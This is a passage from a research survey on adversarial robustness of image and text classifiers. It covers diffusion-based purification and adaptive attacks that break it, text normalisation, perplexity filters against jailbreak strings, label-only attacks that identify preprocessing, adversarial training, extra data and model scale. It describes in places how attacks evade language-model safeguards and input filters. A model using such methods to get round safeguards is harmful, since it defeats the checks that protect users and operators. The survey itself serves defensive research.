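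Defense-GAN, which replaces an image of a digit with the closest one that a generative model can produce, failed only partially. Athalye and colleagues found misclassified digits that the generative model could produce. A perfect cleaner would leave such an image unchanged, because the closest match is the image itself. In practice the cleaner was imperfect, and the attack succeeded on only 45% of images.

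### Purification with a diffusion model

Better generative models revived the idea. A diffusion model learns to turn a noisy image into a slightly less noisy one, and repeats this many times to produce a picture. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one as a cleaner named DiffPure. It first adds noise to the possibly adversarial image $x_a$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\eta.$$

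Here $\eta$ is random noise, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t^*$ rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

The added noise should mask the perturbation. At the level used for CIFAR-10 and with the usual noise schedule, $\alpha$ is about 0.90. Relative to the image, the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, while an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each value by at most 8. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and adversarial images become more similar as the noise increases, but too much noise also erases the object. The proof concerns whole distributions, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular image gets its correct label back.

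DiffPure can be used without retraining the classifier and makes no assumption about the attack. On CIFAR-10, a classifier using DiffPure labelled 89.0% of clean images correctly and 70.6% under attack with $\epsilon = 8/255$. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the figures were 67.8% and 40.9% with $\epsilon = 4/255$. Nie and colleagues measured accuracy under attack on 512 images because each attack took so much computation.

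Nie and colleagues had tested an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, but the gradient this attack needs is difficult to calculate. The cleaning runs a large network dozens of times in a row, and an exact gradient requires storing the results of every run, which takes more memory than most computers have. They used the adjoint method, which saves memory by recomputing those results backwards with a numerical solver, but the solver's errors carry over into the gradient.

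Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the long cleaning process with a shorter one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. They could then compute its gradient directly and use it to attack the full defence. Under PGD averaged over random noise, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.4% with the adjoint method to 46.8%. They reached similar results for other cleaners:

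| Defence | Earlier gradient approximation | Direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| GDMP, a diffusion purifier | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP, a related purifier | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO, not based on diffusion | 47.2% | 0.0% |

The earlier approximation in this table treats cleaning as if it did nothing. It broke the defences of 2018 but works badly here, presumably because a diffusion model changes the image much more than rounding does. Lee and Kim also tested SODEF, another non-diffusion defence, on top of an already robust classifier. Adding SODEF lowered the classifier's robust accuracy from 53.7% to 49.3%.

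Even 46.8% may overstate how much of the perturbation DiffPure removes. Nie and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9% when the model removed the noise without adding fresh randomness along the way. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested this further by giving the attacker the random draws in advance. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the resulting accuracy as 16.8%. A real attacker wouldn't have those draws, so this figure doesn't estimate how DiffPure would do in use. But it suggests that the defence works mostly because the attacker can't predict the randomness, and that the cleaning itself contributes little.

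An attacker who can resubmit an image can exploit this randomness. Suppose an adversarial image misleads the system on 30% of the random draws. A single test will usually record a success for the defence, but if the attacker submits the image five times, the chance that at least one attempt works is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) both criticise earlier evaluations for testing each image only once. Repeated attempts are useful to someone trying to upload a forbidden picture, who needs only one success. They are less useful to someone trying to mislead a car with a sticker, because the sticker has to work most of the time.

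The same errors keep appearing in tests of newer cleaners. CLIPure adjusts an image's CLIP embedding, rather than the image itself, until the embedding resembles that of a clean image. Its two versions had reported robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% on CIFAR-10. *TARO* (2026) found that the attack in these tests had used an incomplete gradient, which ignored how the adjustment depended on the input. With the full gradient, both versions scored 0.0%. *TARO* proposes its own cleaner and warns against dismissing the whole approach, but anyone proposing such a defence now has to show that the attack used correct gradients.

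Getting correct gradients can take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes two attacks on a diffusion purifier. The first used a simpler network to approximate the gradient and left accuracy at 69%, no lower than without an attack. The second took two days on two data-centre graphics processors and cut average accuracy to 19.9%, from 70.7% on clean images. By the standards of Athalye and colleagues, slowing an attack doesn't make a defence more robust, but four processor-days might still be too much for a fraudster who could use cruder methods instead.

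Some of the newest tests concern AI agents that read web pages as images. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests several purifiers against an attack that uses gradients through every denoising step. On 20 shop pages, running the attack for longer lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 points and another's by 2.5, so the shorter attack had made the first look more robust than it was. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 128/255, the two purifiers still scored 35% and 30%. Changes that large can turn the whole page a uniform grey, leaving the agent to guess. Unless guessing would be right about a third of the time, a stronger attack could lower these scores too.

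### Cleaning text

Text is easier to clean than images because many altered characters have an obvious original, whereas a slightly altered pixel has no correct value to restore. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022) cites Boucher and colleagues, who studied language systems from Microsoft, Google, Facebook and IBM and concluded that these services needed thorough input cleaning.

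Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, contains many characters that look alike. For example, a reader can't tell the Latin "i" from the Cyrillic "і". The table shows how a tokeniser might split an altered word from the earlier film review, "The film was a delightful surprise", and what two kinds of normalisation do to that word (the splits are illustrative).

| Alteration | Tokens before cleaning | After compatibility normalisation | After mapping look-alikes as well |
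|---|---|---|---|
| None | delightful | delightful | delightful |
| Full-width "ｄ" in "delightful" | ｄ, elight, ful | delightful | delightful |
| Cyrillic "і" in "delightful" | del, і, ght, ful | del, і, ght, ful | delightful |
| "shock" in place of "surprise" | shock | shock | shock |

Compatibility normalisation (NFKC) replaces characters that Unicode defines as variants of others, such as the wide letters used in East Asian typesetting. It doesn't change the Cyrillic letter, which belongs to another alphabet. To catch that letter, a developer also needs a list of look-alikes, which the Unicode Consortium publishes. Once the cleaner has restored the word, the classifier receives the same tokens as for the original review.

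Both steps leave the synonym unchanged because "shock" is an ordinary English word in ordinary letters. Normalisation would therefore not have stopped the score-based and label-only attacks in earlier sections, which both ended with "The film was a pleasant shock".

Replacing look-alike characters with Latin letters can also damage ordinary text. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, consists of three Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin ones, so a cleaner that replaces every look-alike would turn it into "cop". Restricting replacement to words that mix alphabets avoids this, but an attacker could then evade the cleaner by writing the English word "cop" entirely in Cyrillic letters.

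**Spelling correction** deals with ordinary typing errors. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) placed a word recogniser, a network that guesses the intended word, in front of a classifier. One well-chosen character change had reduced the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier from 90.3% to 45.8%. With the word recogniser, accuracy rose to 75%. The remaining errors are harder to prevent because a typo can produce another real word. For example, "a fan film" might be a misspelling of "a fun film" or might mean a film made by fans.

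**Rewriting** can remove alterations that have no single correct original. A language model asked to put "The film was a pleasant shock" more naturally would probably write "The film was a pleasant surprise", which the classifier gets right. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, trained a model called ATINTER to do this. On short film reviews, it improved accuracy under attack by more than 4 percentage points over the best earlier defence, and reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews by 0.5 points, compared with 2.5 for that defence. *Text Laundering* (2023) applies a similar idea with a rewriter that learned from a large language model.

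Rewriting requires running another model on every input, and the rewriter can change the meaning. For example, it might turn a sarcastic review into sincere praise. The rewriter is also a model, so it can be attacked too. Someone who can query the complete system sees its final label and can keep any change that still works after rewriting.

**Retokenisation** splits words into different tokens from usual, for example "shock" into "sh" and "ock". This disrupts attacks such as GCG, which choose tokens for their exact effect on a language model. It probably does little against attacks that swap in synonyms, because a synonym's effect depends on its meaning.

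**Perplexity filters** reject text that a language model finds improbable. For a text of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, each computed from the tokens before it, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

An average logprob of −2 gives a perplexity of about 7, and an average of −8 gives about 3,000. GCG's gibberish-like strings have very high perplexity, so a perplexity filter catches them easily. Fluent rewordings don't have unusually high perplexity, and attackers can check for fluency before sending anything, as LBA does. A strict filter will also reject code, tables and badly typed messages from honest users.

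In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested perplexity filters, paraphrasing and retokenisation as defences against attacks on language models' safeguards. They argued that adaptive attacks were harder against language models than against image models because the methods for optimising text were weak and needed a lot of computation. That advantage had gone by October 2025, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks bypassed 12 published language-model defences, most with success rates above 90%.

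### Cleaning against attackers without gradients

The attacks that broke image cleaning needed the weights of both the classifier and the cleaner. A label-only attacker doesn't need gradients, because every label reflects the whole system, including the cleaning. Brendel and colleagues therefore argued that label-only attacks are less affected by simple defences than attacks that use gradients or scores.

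Later experiments partly contradict this. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) put ordinary image-processing steps in front of an ImageNet classifier. Without these steps, a standard label-only attack found adversarial images at an average straight-line distance of 3.7 from the originals. With a step unknown to the attacker, the average rose to as much as 28.5. Many different images become identical after cleaning, so the attacker keeps using queries on changes that never reach the model. Wu and colleagues' losses from file handling are an accidental example of this effect.

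The attack works much better once the attacker knows the cleaning step. If a service crops an image, the attacker can ignore the border. If it shrinks the image, the attacker can search at the smaller size, then calculate the least visible change to the full image that produces the same result when shrunk. For rounding and JPEG compression, the attacker applies the same step to each noisy query before sending it, to see which part of the noise will reach the model.

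The table gives average distances for untargeted HopSkipJump. Without any preprocessing, the figure was 3.6.

| Step in front of the classifier | Attacker doesn't know the step | Attacker knows the step |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels, keeping the nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
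| Colour depth of 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |
| Denoising by a neural network | 24.4 | 10.5 |

Some of the increases in the middle column look worse for the attacker than they are. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 21 times as many values as one of 224 by 224, so the same change per pixel gives a distance 4.6 times as large, which accounts for the entire rise from 3.6 to 16.5. The average change to each pixel value was no greater than before, although the attacker wasted perturbation on pixels that the service discards.

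When images were cleaned with JPEG compression or reduced colour depth, an attacker who knew about the cleaning could mislead the classifier with smaller changes than if there had been no cleaning. The jump described earlier is probably the reason. If a pixel value is close to a rounding threshold, a slight change can push it across, and rounding then enlarges that change before it reaches the classifier.

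An attacker can also find out which step a service uses. Sitawarin and colleagues do this by testing guesses:

1. Find two images that get different labels although they differ in one pixel, by 1/255. This takes about 40 queries.
2. Guess a cleaning step, such as bilinear shrinking to 224 pixels.
3. Alter both images in a way that the guessed step would undo completely, and query them again.
4. If the guess is right, both labels stay the same. If it's wrong, some of the alteration reaches the model, and the two images are so close to the decision boundary that at least one label will probably change.

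They tested this on public Hugging Face models, whose published settings let them check the answers. Identifying a crop took 52 queries on average, and a JPEG setting took 70. An unusual image size took 632, but only 49 if the attacker tried common sizes first. At a dollar per 1,000 queries, 632 queries cost about 63 cents, and the attacker pays only once for any number of images. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* likewise reports that most defences built into image scaling fail against a label-only attack that takes the scaling into account.

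Hiding a standard cleaning step therefore gives little lasting protection. An unusual step may give more, because the attacker can only confirm steps they have guessed, and even with full knowledge of the neural compressor the attack regained less than half of the effectiveness it had lost. In their tests on public models, Sitawarin and colleagues identified only cropping, resizing and JPEG compression, so it is still unknown how many queries an attacker would need to identify a privately trained cleaner.

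Random cleaning should be even harder to attack. If the service adds fresh noise each time, an image near the decision boundary can change its label even when the attacker hasn't altered it, which would disrupt both the test above and the binary searches in HopSkipJump and RayS. Sitawarin and colleagues cite two studies in which small amounts of random noise hindered all the label-only attacks of the time, although such noise does little against an attacker who has the model's weights. An attacker without them can repeat each query and count the labels. It takes about 100 repeats to distinguish an image that gets the wrong label 60% of the time from one that gets it 50% of the time. If every query needed that many, an untargeted RayS attack would cost $57 instead of 57 cents. The repetition would also produce the kind of traffic that Blacklight detects.

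Attackers who prepare their images on a surrogate model avoid these queries, but their attacks have little effect if they ignore the cleaning. When Guo and colleagues made adversarial images on an ordinary ResNet-50 and sent them to a different network behind three combined transformations, that network's accuracy was 70% to 72%, compared with 75% on clean images.

An attacker who includes a public cleaner in the surrogate model does far better. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of images optimised against one diffusion purifier on eight other cleaners, including JPEG compression, simple filters and DiffPure. The attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with a perturbation budget of only 4/255 and no queries. The researchers conclude that switching at random between several cleaners may not help either, because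 one image can defeat many of them.

The surrogate and target used the same classifier in this test. A real attacker would rarely have the target's classifier, so 80.4% is too high an estimate for an unknown commercial system. Images optimised against a weak cleaner transferred poorly to the stronger diffusion purifiers. However, the attacker didn't need the defender's own cleaner, because a good public one of the same kind was enough.

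## Does more varied training data help?

More varied training data can make a model much harder to mislead, but only if the developer also trains it on adversarial inputs. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 photographs to the adversarial training of a CIFAR-10 classifier, which raised its accuracy on adversarial inputs from 55.4% to 62.5%. Ordinary training on the same photographs gave 0%. The protection also depends on the kind of attack used in training, and it has been small for text classifiers.

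"More diverse data" can mean three things. A developer can collect more examples of the same kind, such as more photographs of cats and dogs from the same website. They can add examples from other sources, such as drawings or pictures taken at night. Or they can make adversarial inputs and train the model on them with the correct labels. All three change the model itself, so unlike with input cleaning, an attacker has no separate step to discover and work around.

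### Why robustness can take more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied an artificial problem with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each example consists of $d$ numbers:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*, \sigma^2 I).$$

Each example is the average of its class, $\theta^*$ or $-\theta^*$, plus independent random noise of strength $\sigma$ in each of its $d$ entries. The average $\theta^*$ is assumed to have length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical entry is about 1 in size, and $\sigma$ is assumed to be at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

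Under these assumptions, one training example is enough for good ordinary accuracy. A linear classifier that uses $yx$ as its weights will, with high probability, get at most 1% of new examples wrong. To get at most 1% wrong under attack with $p = \infty$, it is enough to average $n$ examples, where

$$n \ge c\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

for budgets between $\frac{1}{4}d^{-1/4}$ and $\frac{1}{4}$. Here $c$ is a fixed constant. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, again up to a constant, any classifier does little better under attack than guessing.

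A CIFAR-10 photograph has $d = 3{,}072$, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, but the formula also contains $\epsilon^2$ and the constant, so robustness doesn't necessarily take 55 times as many examples. Suppose every entry of $\theta^*$ is +1 or −1, $\sigma$ is 4.5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.25. A classifier built from one example has weights that are mostly noise. On new examples this noise largely cancels out over 3,072 numbers, and the classifier is wrong only about 0.4% of the time. But an attacker can shift every number against the sign of its weight, so the effects add up instead of cancelling, which raises the error to about 40%. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights and brings the error under attack below 1%.

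In this case a robust classifier needs four training examples instead of one. The gap grows with input size, and for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels $\sqrt{d}$ is 388. Real photographs don't form two round clouds, so the formula can't predict how many photographs a robust classifier needs.

The result also depends on the kind of data. In a second artificial problem, every number in an unaltered example is either +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each number to the nearer of the two removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST's digits are almost black and white, and adding a similar step to an MNIST classifier greatly reduced how many examples it needed. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

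Schmidt and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial images. Under attack, it classified nearly all of its training images correctly, but only 47% of the test images. The network was therefore large enough to be robust on images it had seen, but this robustness often failed to extend to new ones. More training data might reduce this gap.

### How adversarial training works and what it costs

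Adversarial training looks for the weights $\theta$ that do best against the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x', y)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. The developer can't solve either exactly and alternates between them:

1. Take a batch of training examples with their correct labels.
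2. Run PGD against the current model to find an altered version of each example with a high loss.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered versions, keeping the original labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated model.

The developer has to make new adversarial inputs throughout training, because those that misled the old weights may not mislead the new ones.

Adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes about eleven passes through the network per update, instead of one. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) likewise says that adversarial training takes at least ten times as long as ordinary training.

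Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 it raised robust accuracy from 0% to 45.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 96.0% to 87.3%. A service using the adversarially trained classifier would therefore make about three times as many errors on ordinary photographs, whether or not anyone attacked it. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, clean accuracy fell from 81.0% to 59.1%. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and still finds a substantial loss of clean accuracy.

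A common variant named TRADES lets the developer adjust this trade-off. It adds a penalty, weighted by a factor $\beta$, for how much the model's probabilities change under attack. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) raised $\beta$ from 2 to 5 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose from 62.3% to 63.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.1%. Raising $\beta$ from 5 to 8 lowered both.

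The protection from adversarial training doesn't depend on what the attacker can see. In Chen and Gu's tests, a standard adversarially trained classifier was almost as robust against an attacker who could see its weights as against one who could see only its output labels.

### What extra images add

The table shows how extra data changed the results of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 8/255$. All three studies used the same type of network, but their attacks and training settings differed, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

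| Extra data | Study | Robust accuracy without | Robust accuracy with | Clean accuracy without | Clean accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 unlabelled photographs | Carmon and colleagues | 55.4% | 62.5% | 84.9% | 89.7% |
| Pretraining on ImageNet | Hendrycks and colleagues | 45.8% | 57.4% | 87.3% | 87.1% |
| 1 million generated images | Wang and colleagues | 54.4% | 63.4% | 84.6% | 91.1% |

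Carmon and colleagues took their photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, which is also the source of CIFAR-10. They used an ordinary classifier to select pictures that seemed to fit the ten classes and to guess their labels. Wrong guesses did little harm. In a test on photographs of house numbers, with $\epsilon = 4/255$, extra images raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0% with guessed labels and to 86.4% with the true ones. This is probably because robustness mainly requires the model to give the same answer for all inputs close to a photograph, which it can learn without a reliable label.

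They also measured certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a proof rules out any successful perturbation within the budget. The extra photographs raised it from 58.6% to 63.8% with $\epsilon = 2/255$. This is stronger evidence than a test with PGD, because a better attack cannot lower certified accuracy.

Hendrycks and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs to 32 by 32 pixels and trained a classifier adversarially on them, then briefly on CIFAR-10. Most of the benefit didn't depend on seeing the same kinds of object, since removing the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 lowered robust accuracy by only about 1 percentage point in a smaller network. Pretraining without adversarial inputs gave no substantial robustness. Their reported robust accuracy of 57.4% is somewhat too high, since Carmon and colleagues cite a test with 1,000 restarts of PGD that reduced it to 52.9%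 on a tenth of the test images.

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) seems to disagree about unrelated images. It found that increasing the number of extra photographs from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy by 1.83 percentage points, and concluded that more data helps as long as the images relate to CIFAR-10. Labels probably explain the difference. An ImageNet photograph of a teapot keeps the label "teapot" during pretraining, but a teapot added to CIFAR-10's training set has to be given one of ten labels, all of them wrong. Even so, Carmon and colleagues saw a noticeable gain when half of the extra images were irrelevant.

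Wang and colleagues generated their images with a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training photographs, so the images added no information from outside the dataset. They did make it harder for the classifier to memorise its training data. Without generated images, robust accuracy peaked at 54.4% after 91 of 400 rounds of training, then fell to 45.3%. With a million of them, robust accuracy was at its highest when training ended. The classifier saw 50,000 images per round in both cases, so the gain didn't come from extra computation.

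Adding more generated images soon brought smaller gains. With the same network and training length, robust accuracy was 58.9% with 100,000 generated images, 62.8% with 500,000 and 64.5% with 50 million. Image quality also affected robust accuracy, which was only 57.8% with a million cruder images made with 5 denoising steps instead of 20.

A larger network trained for longer on 50 million images reached 70.7% accuracy under attack and 93.3% on clean images. Training took 2,000 rounds of 50,000 images. With ten PGD steps per image, that is more than a billion passes through the network on tiny images.

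Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also trained their classifier to imitate the internal representations of a diffusion model. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.3% to 72.0%. On ImageNet, with a budget of $\epsilon = 4/255$, adding 4 million generated images raised robust accuracy from 49.4% to 54.3% for one classifier and from 51.6% to 54.9% for another. *LipNeXt* (2026), which builds a model for certified accuracy, reports that this accuracy started to fall as the model grew, and that adding generated images improved the results.

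Even the best of these CIFAR-10 classifiers gets more than a quarter of the images wrong under attack. More data may not eliminate these errors. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90% as data and models grew, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people.

### Variety without an attacker

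Developers often make training data more varied through augmentation, which means randomly changing existing images. The usual method crops and flips them. Cutout also covers part of each image, CutMix replaces part of it with a piece of another image, and AutoAugment and RandAugment combine changes such as rotating the image and altering its colours.

Carmon and colleagues found that Cutout and AutoAugment considerably improved accuracy on unaltered images but added essentially nothing to the robustness of adversarially trained models. Wang and colleagues compared cropping and flipping with five more elaborate schemes, using a million generated images with each. Robust accuracy was 63.35% with cropping and flipping, and between 62.81% and 63.30% with the others. One of the five, IDBH, was designed for adversarial training and had done best in earlier tests without extra data. Augmentation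 may therefore still help developers who can't get or generate more images.

Random changes to training data prepare a model poorly for an attack because most of the effects of random noise cancel out, as in the linear model described earlier. A developer could add random noise to millions of training images without producing a pattern as harmful as the one an attacker computes. Rotations and colour changes are larger than this noise, but they aren't aimed at the model's weaknesses either.

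Extra data can therefore help a model handle natural variation without protecting it against attacks. When Carmon and colleagues used their 500,000 photographs in ordinary training, accuracy on unaltered images rose by 0.4 percentage points to 96.4%, but PGD still misled the classifier on every image. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining helped with another everyday problem, mislabelled training data, reducing the average error on CIFAR-10 from 28.7% to 15.9%.

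Commercial models were presumably trained on far more varied pictures than any CIFAR-10 classifier, yet the transfer attacks described earlier still succeeded against GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on most images.

### Attacks that differ from the one used in training

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist the perturbations that the training attack finds. With $p = \infty$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$, that attack changes each pixel value by at most 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. An attacker limited instead to a Euclidean distance ($p = 2$) of 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, can put the whole change into one pixel value and move it by about 128 steps, a kind of change that was absent from training.

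Wang and colleagues trained two versions of the same network on 50 million generated images, one for each kind of budget. Under attack with a straight-line budget of 0.5, the version trained for that kind of budget had a robust accuracy of 84.9%. Huang and colleagues list 69.8% for the version trained with $p = \infty$, so some protection carried over, but robust accuracy was 15 percentage points lower. The digit classifier trained by Mądry and colleagues did far worse in the same situation, with a robust accuracy of 2.4% under Square Attack, as noted earlier.

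Adding data can widen this gap. In the ImageNet tests by Huang and colleagues, adding generated images raised one classifier's robust accuracy from 51.6% to 54.9% against the kind of attack used in training, but lowered it from 53.3% to 50.8% against a straight-line attack. The other classifier improved against both.

A developer can train against several attacks by replacing the inner maximum with the worst result over all of them:

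$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{k}\;\max_{x' \in S_k(x)} J(\theta, x', y)\right],$$

where $S_k(x)$ is the set of altered inputs that attack $k$ allows. This widens the protection to every attack on the list, but three attacks of ten steps each would take about 31 passes per update instead of 11. The model will probably also be less robust to each attack than a model trained on that attack alone, because the same weights have to satisfy more demands. It still gets no assurance against an attack that isn't on the list.

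A model can be weaker against an attacker who chooses the method than separate tests of each attack suggest. If a classifier has a robust accuracy of 60% against each of two attacks, it could withstand both on anywhere from 20% to 60% of images. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests models under three distance measures and claims that this exposes failures that a single measure misses.

### Text classifiers and language models

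Adversarial training is harder for text because the developer can't find the worst wording with a few gradient steps. Even the six-word film review from earlier had 15,625 versions when each word had four alternatives. Many methods therefore alter the lists of numbers that represent the tokens instead of the words.

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) compared eight defences on six datasets. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT are forms of adversarial training that alter the token representations. The other five only discourage overconfidence during training. For example, label smoothing trains the model on the label "90% positive" instead of "100% positive", and Flooding-X keeps the training loss from falling below a set level. The table shows the results for RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on sentences from film reviews. The TextBugger attack misspells words as well as replacing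 them.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 7.8% | 31.5% | 1 |
| PGD | 94.3% | 8.8% | 34.2% | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 95.1% | 6.4% | 36.9% | 2.6 |
| TAVAT | 95.2% | 9.2% | 37.4% | 4.2 |
| Flooding-X | 95.0% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 1.2 |
| Label smoothing | 94.3% | 11.6% | 44.8% | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 94.5% | 23.5% | 52.5% | 1.2 |
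| Temperature scaling (TTSO) | 94.7% | 45.6% | 56.8% | 1.1 |
| TTSO++ | 94.8% | 48.9% | 59.9% | 1.1 |

Unlike in the image tests, adversarial training did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs here, but it gave very little protection. Wang and Lin note the common explanation that altered token representations may not correspond to any real text. A model can learn to tolerate small shifts in the numbers that represent "surprise" without learning that "shock" can mean the same thing.

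The success of temperature scaling needs more scrutiny. During training, TTSO divides the logits by 10 before computing the probabilities, so the model has to produce logits ten times as far apart to reach the same probability. If the finished classifier leaves out the division, its probabilities will be extremely close to 0 or 1. That would hide the differences TextFooler relies on, as in the earlier example where a provider multiplied the logits by 20. Wang and Lin say the method softens the model's predictions and counteracts this illusion of robustness, but that is plausible only if the classifier also divides its logits after training.

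Both attacks in the comparison use the model's output probabilities, and Wang and Lin ran them with their default settings. A label-only attack such as LBA, which ignores those probabilities, would be a better test. Until someone runs one, the jump from 7.8% to 48.9% is weak evidence that the classifier makes fewer mistakes. On a dataset of three-choice questions about everyday social situations, the advantage almost disappeared. Accuracy under TextFooler was 58.0% without a defence, 62.3% with TAVAT and 63.0% with TTSO++.

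TTSO++ is supposed to improve on TTSO by adjusting the temperature according to the model's uncertainty. With two classes and the published settings, the temperature can only vary between 10 and about 10.35, so this adjustment is unlikely to explain much of the difference between the two methods.

A developer can also add altered sentences to the training data, such as "The film was a pleasant shock" with the label "positive". The model would then probably classify that sentence correctly, but an attacker could replace "shock" with "jolt". Shaw and colleagues claim that adversarial training helps text models withstand unseen adversarial examples, but they also list weakness to specific attacks as a limit of current defences.

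Training a language model on a varied collection of adversarial prompts has the same weakness. The collection is a substitute for the worst-case attack in the training objective, and an attacker can search for prompts outside it. Some of the 12 defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed in 2025 involved training the model on examples of attacks.

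## Are larger models harder to fool?

Larger models are harder to mislead on some tasks, but a developer can't rely on size alone. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked text classifiers that ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (weights). On film reviews, the attack success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest classifier to under 20% against the largest. On spam, it rose over a fiftyfold increase in size. Shaw and colleagues' claim that smaller transformers are more vulnerable therefore holds for some tasks but not others. Size is more useful when combined with adversarial training, because larger models need fewer adversarial examples to become robust, though each example takes more compute to train on.

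### Why robustness may need many parameters

A model can usually fit $n$ training examples with about $n$ parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting them smoothly can take about $nd$ parameters, where $d$ is the number of values in each input. They measure a model's sensitivity by its Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which its output changes as the input moves. For a model $f$ with $p$ parameters, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they show that with high probability

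$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the labels, and $\gamma$ is how far the model's average squared error on the training data falls below $\sigma^2$. The error can fall below $\sigma^2$ only if the model memorises some of the noise, such as wrong labels on photographs.

The theorem also assumes that no parameter is extremely large and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Round clouds of points in many dimensions satisfy isoperimetry, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such clouds.

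The proof counts functions. Under isoperimetry, a single function with sensitivity $L$ is so nearly constant that its chance of matching $n$ random labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about

$$e^{\,p - nd/L^2},$$

which is tiny unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

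CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. For a model with 1.5 million parameters, the bound on sensitivity, $\sqrt{nd/p}$, is about 10. The theorem scales the inputs so that typical examples are about a distance of 1 apart, and its labels run from −1 to 1. A sensitivity of 10 would let the output change from one label to the other within a distance of 0.2. With 154 million parameters, the bound falls to 1, and the theorem no longer rules out a smooth model.

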